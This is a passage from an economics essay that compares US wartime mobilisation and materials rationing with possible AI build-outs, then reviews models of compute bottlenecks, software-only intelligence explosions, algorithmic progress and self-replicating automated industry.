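Ordering too much could also reduce output. Suppose a shipyard gets enough steel for ten ships but starts fifteen. If it divides the steel equally, it ends the year with fifteen ships, each two-thirds finished, and none can sail. Something similar happened in 1942. Inspectors found shipyards holding steel they could not use for 18 months, while other yards urgently needed steel for ships to fight submarines. Scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials did not arrive.

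According to HistoryNet, the Army signed contracts for far more than manufacturers could make with the available materials, and manufacturers then exaggerated their needs to get a larger share. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone".

General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply services, dismissed the economists' report and wanted it kept from thoughtful people, which gave Lacey his title. Many officers believed Nelson was pampering civilians, and military officials demanded in the board's meetings that he stop more civilian production. Consumers were indeed still well supplied in 1942, but a factory that stopped making refrigerators could not immediately make the valves and forgings that warships lacked.

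On 6 October Nathan told the board that the programmes for 1943 totalled $115 billion, which was impossible to achieve. The Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men* recounts that the board's chairman asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the programmes, and that Somervell's criticism was rejected. The committee's minutes show that the Joint Chiefs cut munitions and construction for 1943 from $92.9 billion to $80.1 billion, or 14%. The $115 billion probably included spending besides munitions and construction. The cuts were $3.7 billion for aircraft, $3 billion for the Navy and $6.9 billion for the Army's supply programme, while a miscellaneous category grew by $0.8 billion.

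Kuznets welcomed the cut but thought much of it was made to the wrong programs. The largest reductions were in equipment for ground troops, which was easier to make than aircraft or small warships. The revised plan still called for 107,000 planes, and committee members doubted there would be enough aluminium parts. The services later lowered the 1943 schedule to about 86,000 planes.

Even a fully equipped army would have had too few ships to carry it, so further spending on tanks would mostly have produced tanks that stayed in warehouses. Two members of Nathan's staff calculated that shipping would probably allow about 2.5 million American soldiers to be overseas at the end of 1943, with another 2.6 million needed at home. The Army planned to have 7.8 million in total. The remaining 2.7 million would neither fight nor work in factories, although the committee acknowledged there might be military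 reasons to recruit them early.

### Permission to buy steel

Money no longer determined who got materials, so the government needed another way to allocate them. It began by ranking contracts, with A-1 ahead of A-2 and so on. Officials gave too many contracts the top rank because nobody wanted the blame for a late delivery. The government then divided A-1 into ten grades and later added higher ones, but an A-1 rating had become little more than permission to look for materials.

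The Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942, replaced the ranking with fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. Every quarter, the Army, the Navy and the other agencies submitted their needs. A committee compared these needs with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed parts of it to their suppliers. Each order to a mill carried an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket. A company still had to pay for its steel, but it couldn't buy any without a number. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

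The plan required an enormous amount of paperwork. *Industrial Mobilization* lists 13 categories of carbon steel, ten of alloy steel and 21 of aluminium. Yet it was simpler than the scheme it replaced, which had tried to determine each factory's needs from Washington.

Many historians have credited the plan with the production triumph of 1943. The output of munitions, measured at 1943 costs, rose from $2.8 billion in 1940 to $31.6 billion in 1942 and $56.4 billion in 1943. But Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, point out that the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when monthly output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Their figures for the fourth quarter of that year also suggest that metals were no longer very scarce:

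| | Expected supply | Requested by agencies | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel, million short tons | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper, million pounds | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium, million pounds | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27% more steel than the mills could supply but then left part of their allotments unused, which suggests that they didn't badly need all of it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that the plan came too late to explain the success, though their statistical tests can't rule out a small benefit. The earlier cut in orders may also have helped end the shortage before the plan took effect.

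The mobilisation has been compared to a gold rush. The government offered good prices, and companies and workers hurried to earn the money. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40% between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, the main American aluminium producer, had been criticised for expanding too slowly. It started building when a government corporation offered contracts with good profits and little risk, and it tripled its production between 1941 and 1943. Guarantees to TSMC in 2023 might have worked the same way, although a fab takes longer to build than an aluminium plant.

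### Finding substitutes

Government authority and technical knowledge sometimes made it possible to substitute another material for a scarce one. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, needed huge electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. Copper for their coils was scarce, but silver conducts electricity slightly better, and the Treasury had a large stock of it. The project borrowed thousands of tons and returned nearly all of it after the war. No private company could have arranged such a loan, and even the government could do so only because a large stock of a suitable material already existed.

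Rubber took longer to replace. Japan's conquests cut off more than 90% of American imports of natural rubber. In July 1942 the government expected to have 631,000 tons by the start of 1944, but it needed 842,000 tons, not counting tyres for private cars. Chemists knew how to make synthetic rubber, but the new plants could supply little before 1943. If the plants ran four months late, the country would not have enough. The government therefore rationed petrol to save tyres. It also gave one official, William Jeffers, wide powers over rubber. His plants needed many of the same parts as warships and aircraft, so speeding up one programme could delay another.

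### Did the rush teach factories anything?

The older view is that the war made American industry more productive because workers learned on the job. The best-known evidence comes from shipyards, where output per hour fell at first, while new workers were being trained, but rose steadily from late 1942. Building many identical ships let workers reuse steel-cutting templates, for example. Aircraft factories made similar gains when new plants began to specialise in one model.

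The economic historian Alexander Field disagrees. He found that productivity in American manufacturing, measured as output relative to labour and capital together, fell between 1941 and 1945. Managers had to make unfamiliar products in a hurry, with irregular supplies. Much of what they learned was also of little use after the war, when demand for bombers and other military goods fell.

War industries could improve quickly and still be less efficient than peacetime industries. Suppose a car factory switches to bombers and is at first half as efficient as before. If its efficiency then rises by 50%, it is still only 75% as efficient as it was at making cars. Kuznets estimated that war industries were about 75% as efficient as comparable peacetime industries in the first half of 1943. In aircraft engine factories, 73% of the steel ended up as waste. But bombers had no normal market price, so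 any estimate of wartime productivity depends on how economists value weapons.

An AI mobilisation could have the same problem if governments paid many inexperienced companies to build chip factories at once. The total supply of chips might grow even if the average new factory produced fewer good chips per dollar than TSMC does. Unlike bombers, the chips would still be useful for at least several years after the emergency ended.

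### When firms cannot go bankrupt

In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai described socialist economies in which money hardly limited state-owned firms, even in peacetime. When a firm lost money, the state usually rescued it with a subsidy, a tax cut or a new loan. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint.

A manager who doesn't have to fear bankruptcy has little reason to economise. He asks for more machines and materials than he needs, because a larger firm brings him prestige and the state bears the losses. When every firm does this, suppliers can't meet the demand. Managers then hoard whatever they can get in case the next delivery doesn't come, which makes the shortage worse.

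Fixed prices could also explain the shortages, since buyers want too much of anything that is cheap. Kornai replied that higher prices do little to restrain a firm that can count on the state to pay them. American war contractors had both low controlled prices and a customer who covered most of their costs, so we can't tell from their behaviour which mattered more. The war ended before the shortages could become permanent.

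AI companies still have to satisfy investors, as OpenAI found in the autumn of 2026. If governments promised to cover the companies' losses, the companies would have less reason to limit their orders. Chip and memory makers would then find it even harder to tell which orders reflected real demand.

### Aschenbrenner's mobilisation

In "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", a section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used wartime borrowing as a precedent for AI investment. He predicted that AI revenue would persuade companies to invest trillions of dollars, and that national security might bring in governments too. The United States borrowed more than 60% of its GDP during the Second World War, he noted, equivalent to over $17 trillion in 2024, and $1 trillion a year for AI is modest by that standard.

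The table compares his forecast with the hyperscalers' total capex, which Wachter and Wachter collected:

| | Aschenbrenner: world AI investment | Capex of five hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $150 billion | $226 billion |
| 2026 | about $500 billion | $755 billion (forecast) |
| 2027 | over $1 trillion | $1.09 trillion (estimate) |
| 2028 | about $2 trillion | |
| 2030 | about $8 trillion | |

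The two columns measure different things, but both grow about 3.3-fold between 2024 and 2026. So far his spending forecast has held up very well, and private companies have done nearly all of the spending. Revenue seems to have come more slowly. He thought a company such as Google or Microsoft might earn $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing sellers of AI, earned about a third of that in the first nine months of the year.

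He also expected power to be the main constraint, but chips ran short first. He proposed using natural gas to meet the need for power. He calculated that about 40 rigs could drill enough wells for 100 gigawatts in under a year, and that the power stations would cost about $100 billion and take around two years to build. He blamed permits and climate commitments for most of the delay. He also feared that TSMC might not try to expand its chip production fast enough, which fits its caution in 2023 and 2024 fairly well.

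Finding enough capital would be much harder after 2027. Eight trillion dollars is about a quarter of what the American economy produces in a year, or of the world's gross saving. Spending on that scale would resemble the war effort and would probably require some of the same taxes and restrictions on consumers.

### Would governments act in time?

Readers of Aschenbrenner's essay argued about what would happen if private money ran out first. One of them used the essay's estimates to attribute about 40% of the growth in effective compute to higher spending, 20% to better chips and 40% to better algorithms. He reasoned that if spending stopped growing in 2028, an advanced AI due in 2029 might come in 2030. His percentages imply a delay of only about eight months, because progress would continue at 60% of its old pace and the last year of work would take 20 months.

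Another reader thought this missed the role of governments. AI that can do long jobs on its own might alarm them before anyone has AI that can do research. If research AI needed a hundred times as much money, companies could not pay for it quickly, and governments would have time to restrict the chips. That might delay AI by many years. If research AI needed only slightly more money, it would arrive before governments acted.

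The size of that gap is unknown, and better algorithms would shrink it. If algorithmic improvements keep cutting the required compute by two-thirds every year, a hundredfold gap closes in about four years without extra spending. The two readers disagreed about whether such improvements would continue.

An alarmed government could also decide to fund AI instead of restricting it. The American mobilisation suggests how long the resulting build-up might take. In May 1940, Roosevelt set up a commission to speed up weapons contracts. Munitions output peaked three and a half years later, at the end of 1943. Even after the attack on Pearl Harbor made the war everyone's priority, output took about two years to reach that peak.

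Several conditions that helped the war economy are missing now. In 1940 millions of Americans were looking for work, while in 2026 electricians and chip factories were already busy. Carmakers could convert their plants to make tanks and aircraft engines, but such plants can't be converted to make today's advanced chips. Civilians accepted rationing because they wanted to win the war and expected it to end. Voters probably wouldn't give up new cars for several years so that a company could train a larger model, unless they felt similarly threatened.

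The War Production Board could also force any American producer to accept war orders, and could seize property if necessary. The US government has no such power over the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the advanced chips and memory. It could lend money to AI companies within months so that they could keep buying from those factories. But if it ordered new chip factories in late 2026, most of their chips would arrive in 2030 or later.

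## AI research without additional computing power

An AI laboratory that cannot add chips for the next few years, because investors have lost interest or chip factories are full, can still use the chips it has to run AI systems that do research. These systems look for better ways to train models. Better methods produce more capable systems, which may find the next improvements faster. If this loop can sustain progress without more hardware, a shortage of capital matters much less than the history of railways or wartime factories suggests. In the most extreme case, called a software-only intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating with the same number of chips and people.

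An AI laboratory has to divide its chips among training new models, running experiments, and running AI researchers. Better software could give it a huge number of AI researchers, but they might spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. A common one is

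Y = [aC<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, C is compute for experiments, L is research labour by people or AI, and a is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = C<sup>a</sup>L<sup>1−a</sup>.

Set a to 0.5, keep compute at 1, and let only research labour grow:

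| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, a hundred times as much labour only doubles output, and even unlimited labour would not raise it further. If σ is 2, output keeps rising as labour is added, and the fixed supply of chips hardly limits it.

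Which case better describes real research depends on what the extra researchers can do without more chips. They might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But if only a large training run can show whether an idea works, having many more good ideas would help little, because the laboratory could test only a few of them.

### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the compute and staff that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek paid for between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during that period. If a 10% change in relative prices leads laboratories to change their compute per employee by more than 10%, σ is above 1. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that laboratories can easily substitute compute for researchers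 and vice versa.

Their second version counts experiments close to the size of the best current models instead of raw compute, and it produced an estimate of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because models grew faster than computation became cheaper. If the price of computation halves while the leading models need four times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs twice as much. In the data, full-size experiments became far more expensive relative to wages, yet the ratio of experiments to employees changed very little. That suggests laboratories couldn't replace experiments with people.

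The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, but the second version requires measurements of that number. Epoch AI, however, has estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and only 10% for final training runs (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The employee counts also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

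When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, their first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Any value below 1 implies a ceiling, but at 0.89 the ceiling in the table's example would be about 300 times the starting output. A laboratory would make a great deal of progress on its existing chips before nearing that ceiling. The ceiling would slow research soon only if σ were well below 1.

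Whitfill and Wu also consider researchers who can predict a large experiment's result from a small one. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. But this gain happens only once, so to escape the limit permanently, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

### Does each improvement pay for the next one?

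Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, avoid having to know σ. They ask how much extra research effort a laboratory gets from each improvement, and whether that is enough to find the next improvement at least as quickly. The answer is the product of three numbers:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
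- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** On their estimate, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** Hardly any data exist on this.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more chips or people. With the first two values, this requires research effort to at least triple when efficiency triples, which means it must grow by about 15% for every point on the index.

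For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, tripled efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.9-fold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

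The table shows what this would mean for a laboratory whose efficiency was tripling every year until its chips and staff stopped growing. It uses their first two values and assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work:

| Extra research effort per index point | First tripling of efficiency | Second tripling | Third tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 years | 5.5 years | 16.4 years |
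| 9% | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| About 15% | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.9 years | 0.7 years | 0.6 years |

At 9%, AI helps a great deal, but progress still slows. Efficiency takes 6.7 years instead of three to reach 27 times its starting level. In the frozen-budget example at the beginning, efficiency kept tripling every year, as in the third row. That assumption was optimistic unless AI contributes more than it seems to now.

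The 9% will probably not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But it could fall as the laboratory runs short of something AI doesn't supply, such as human judgement, good data, or chips for experiments.

Progress could also come in a burst that ends. Suppose training has two stages that use the same amount of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power, the total would fall by only half. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

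An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, somewhat supports this more cautious view. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while human contributors could still find improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, so they are weak evidence about research on the largest models.

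### More AI researchers, or more capable ones

No number of first-year students could do what a leading AI researcher does, yet the models so far treat many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute.

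Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 9,000 more, but only on tasks that AI can do. With σ at 0.5 between tasks, Tadepalli's formula gives the laboratory's research capacity, measured in human researchers:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips do the work of 9,000 people | Efficiency rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 53,000 |
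| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 10%, because work has to wait for humans to finish the other half. If AI goes from doing 90% of the tasks to 99% without becoming more efficient, capacity doesn't change, because the same chips spread their work over more tasks. With a fixed number of chips, only greater efficiency can enlarge the automated workforce, so Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth.

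For progress to accelerate indefinitely, capability and efficiency both have to grow fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. He compares the growth of each with the growth of research inputs, and each ratio has to exceed 1. The ratio is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold.

The efficiency ratio plausibly lies between 0.45 and 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His more robust result is that the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws.

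His model includes compute only as a way to run AI researchers and leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether they would run out of chips for testing. But his appendix includes an estimate of how fast research inputs have grown if compute for experiments is one of them. With that estimate, the efficiency ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.8, because past gains took more chips as well as more people. Software alone would then no longer be enough.

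### How fast algorithms improve

Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about efficiency matters more to his result than all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who wrote *From AGI to ASI* at Google DeepMind, add some others:

| What researchers measured | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
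| First stage of training, small models | 1.5-fold |
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5-fold |
| First stage of training, models of many sizes | 3-fold |
| Running finished open models | about 3-fold |
| Performance across many benchmarks | about 6-fold |
| All stages of training | 10-fold |

In the frozen-budget example, progress that used to take a year takes 2.7 years with 1.5-fold growth, 1.9 years with threefold growth and about 1.5 years with tenfold growth.

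The first two rows, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), raise a more basic problem for the laboratory with fixed chips. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model and replaced its improvements one at a time with older methods. Together, the improvements they tested made less than a tenfold difference.

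Most of the remaining gain seems to exist only for large models. The biggest improvement was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The other large improvement, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, also matters more as models grow.

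Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The two improvements that depend on scale contributed a factor of about 1,300, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6 in eleven years. If that is right, many past gains that seemed to come from ingenuity alone needed ever more chips to have their effect, and a laboratory whose compute had stopped growing in 2012 would have gained very little from them.

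However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 20,000 times as many, so the results for large models are extrapolations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had also looked for improvements that grow with scale but found their effect negligible.

Even if AI research depends on chips, a laboratory that stopped buying them in 2026 would already have an enormous number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if algorithmic gains depend on scale, better algorithms may add much more capability at a large fixed computing budget than at a small one. The laboratory might therefore find plenty of improvements that work with the chips it already has.

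Researchers may also have found large-scale methods because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories with growing budgets had little reason to develop methods suited to small budgets. If compute stopped growing, their AI researchers could search for methods that make better use of existing chips. DeepSeek's savings on communication between chips are a modest example, although DeepSeek's compute was growing when it tested them.

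### Task length when compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute would delay AI. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

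They assume that progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments and on how hard new ideas are to find. When compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to it, and so does the time horizon:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If the exponential growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. If compute stops growing, algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly, as in the first row of the table of triplings.

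The forecast takes future compute from OpenAI's 2025 projection, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

In this forecast, a slowdown in spending would easily delay AI by more than a year, even though compute keeps growing. But the forecast assumes that extra AI researchers do nothing to speed up progress, which rules out a software-only explosion. Whitfill and colleagues show in an appendix that if research labour also matters, its growth could offset part of the slowdown.

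Their test of the link between compute and task length is also limited. It used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same methods. Task length rose similarly with compute in both families, with some levelling off among the largest models.

AI may reach the milestones earlier than these dates. Tadepalli reports that on METR's updated tests the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that pace continued, AI would reach more of the milestones before compute growth slowed, and the delays would be shorter.

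### What the laboratories report

The laboratories' own figures from 2026 suggest that AI now does a good deal of their research work. All of the following are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues collect them:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 had managed 50%.
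- OpenAI wrote in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. An earlier METR trial measured software developers' speed directly and found that AI slowed them down, although it tested tools from early 2025.

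The laboratories were also adding chips throughout this period. Their figures show that AI is useful to a laboratory with growing compute, but not how much it would speed up one with fixed compute.

OpenAI's figure is the most informative about the need for compute. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If it rose from 0.1% to 10%, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have had to divert about a tenth of them from experiments and training. OpenAI presumably thought the AI's work was worth that much compute, but each further increase would leave fewer chips for testing the AI's ideas.

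A laboratory might not stay short of chips for long if its software kept improving. If a new method lets the same chips serve three times as many customers, the laboratory can earn more from each chip, unless competition pushes prices down just as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a second feedback loop, in which more capable AI brings in revenue and the revenue pays for more compute. Higher revenue would also give lenders who had refused the laboratory a reason to reconsider.

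## Automated factories that reproduce themselves

Better software can get more out of existing chips, but new chips, power stations and robots have to come from factories, where people still do much of the work. If AI and robots could do all of it, they would still need existing capital to make more. A steel mill, for example, needs machines made partly of steel. But the stock of capital could grow much faster than it does now because new factories would not need workers, so a shortage of capital could end sooner.

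### One good that makes itself

Imagine an economy that produces a single good, which people can either consume or use as a machine for making more of it. Its capital grows each year by

g = s/v − δ

where *s* is the share of output that people reinvest, *v* is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out in a year. If v is 2, machines worth $100 produce $50 a year. If δ is 5%, reinvesting a quarter of the output adds $12.50 of machines while $5 worth wear out, so the stock grows by 7.5%. Reinvesting everything gives 45%, and the economy doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.45, or about 1.9 years.

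Real economies grow far more slowly, partly because people consume most of what they produce. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes that people consume about four-fifths of output and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. The other reason is that labour is limited. A factory that doubles its machines but can't hire anyone to run them produces little more than before, so v rises and growth falls. If the factory can also buy robots to run the machines, v stays about the same.

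Binder doesn't think current AI is close to doing every job a person can do. His calculations show how fast an economy could grow if AI got that far, but they provide little evidence about how likely AI is to get there.

### From one good to 398 industries

With two industries, the calculation has to include the capital that each one uses indirectly. Suppose a machine maker needs $1 worth of machines and uses up 40 cents' worth of steel for every dollar of yearly output. A steel mill needs $2.50 worth of machines for every dollar of yearly output. A dollar of yearly machine output then requires $1 worth of machines at the machine maker and 0.4 × $2.50 = $1 worth at the mill. So v is 2 again, and the maximum growth rate is again 45%. The economy grows this fast only if it makes steel and machines in the right proportions, because too little steel leaves machine makers idle.

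Binder did the same for 398 American industries in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combined the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. He then used a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. At that rate, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%.

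The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years. Each row adds one more obstacle to those above it:

| | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New capital takes time to build | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
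| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

His main result, that physical output could double roughly every year, comes from the fourth row. He expects a value between the last two columns, because robots need few breaks but machines still need maintenance.

That result depends on cheap robots and computers. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces over a hundred workers. The number of workers replaced depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. In Binder's tables, making robots and chips ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time in the second row from about 11 months to 18,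 with factories running day and night, though he writes that it would not affect growth significantly.

He also assumes that the average delay between paying for something and using it is six months for new buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders spend the money gradually, the average delay for a building is about half its construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the average delay for buildings were two years instead of six months, the economy would still double in about a year and a half.

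The effect of regulation on the growth rate is harder to estimate. According to the summary of a podcast interview with Binder, Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, yearly doubling is possible even under heavy regulation. The 2017 data include the cost of following the rules at the time, such as fitting pollution filters, but not the effect of a law that forbids automated factories or a state that stops approving them, as Texas did with data centres in 2026. When Binder refined the construction times in the third part of the series, he removed all regulatory delay.

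Binder's estimate is cautious in assuming that production methods stay as they were in 2017. In the third part, he assumes builders can leave out offices and driver's cabs, and make cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment if the economy will be a thousand times larger in ten. With such changes he gets doubling times of four to eight months, though he is less sure of most of them than of the original estimate.

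### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to speed up in stages. They call it a rough research note:

| Stage | Growth in physical output or robots | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI tells human workers what to do | about tenfold, once | gaps between average and top workers and firms |
| Robots run factories and build more robots | doubling in about a year at first | value of factories' output relative to their capital |
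| Very small machines build almost anything | doubling in days or weeks | how fast fruit flies and rats multiply |

The tenfold gain comes from multiplying three guesses. Better instructions would make workers twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. According to a shorter version of the paper, the gain would come within a few years.

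That seems too optimistic. Binder cites data showing that an American factory at the 90th percentile gets only about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average one. He attributes only a third of the spread to things AI could improve, such as management. Ten times as much physical output would also take roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, and even perfectly directed workers couldn't make that much without more furnaces and power stations. A shortage of capital would probably end the first stage well before output had grown tenfold.

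The evidence for yearly doubling is better. American factories have capital worth about twice the value they add to their materials each year, so v is close to 2 and the doubling time is about two years. Running the factories day and night under better management could cut that to one year.

Davidson and Hadshar then expect robots to become cheaper with experience, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first three doublings last a year each, the next three last six months each, and so on. They think sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, which is 30 doublings from the 100,000 or so that existed. That would take 30 years at a constant pace, but less than six with this acceleration. Transistors have become cheaper even faster over more than 30 doublings, but Davidson and Hadshar call them an outlier,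 so the six-year figure is speculative. The last stage is even more speculative, because robots, unlike fruit flies, need a chip factory to reproduce.

### Slow chip plants and jobs that robots can't do

Chip plants might hold back everything else because they take so long to build. If new capital waits τ years before it is useful, today's new factories come from the output of an earlier and smaller economy. Binder's third part expresses this as

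g = a × e<sup>−gτ</sup>

where *a* is the growth rate without any wait. The table shows the doubling time if every kind of capital had the same wait and nothing wore out:

| Average wait | a = 50% a year | a = 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 6 months | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 4 years | 3.3 years | 2.3 years |

An economy made up entirely of chip plants would thus double every two to three years, and more productive machines would help it less than they help an economy that builds quickly. But data centres account for only half a percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Builders could also make up for the wait by starting more plants earlier. If the economy grows at 0.59 a year, as in the table's 1.2-year case, tying up capital four years in advance multiplies the cost by e<sup>0.59 × 4</sup>, or about 11. In the similar case where robots and computing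 cost ten times as much, the economy still doubled in a year and a half.

This reply holds only if somebody orders chip plants for an economy ten times the size of today's. TSMC hesitated over a much smaller expansion in 2023. Binder's tables also group the most advanced chips with simpler ones, which could hide a shortage of the machines that only advanced plants use. If AI needed a thousand times as much computing per worker as he assumes, a shortage of chips would slow growth severely until the software became more efficient.

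Robots may also be unable to do certain jobs. The economists Jones and Tonetti compare such jobs to weak links in a chain, because total output depends most on whatever improves slowest. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do the remaining jobs, which assumes that a former accountant, for example, could learn them. If people had to do one task in 20, all of them could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years at his pace. If people had to do one task in five, output could grow only fivefold.

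Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, examines the possibility that the remaining tasks are physical. Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers find movement and perception harder than much of what people consider difficult, such as mathematics. In Bara's model, output grows at a weighted average of the growth of computing and the growth of human labour:

growth of output = (1 − β) × growth of computing + β × growth of labour

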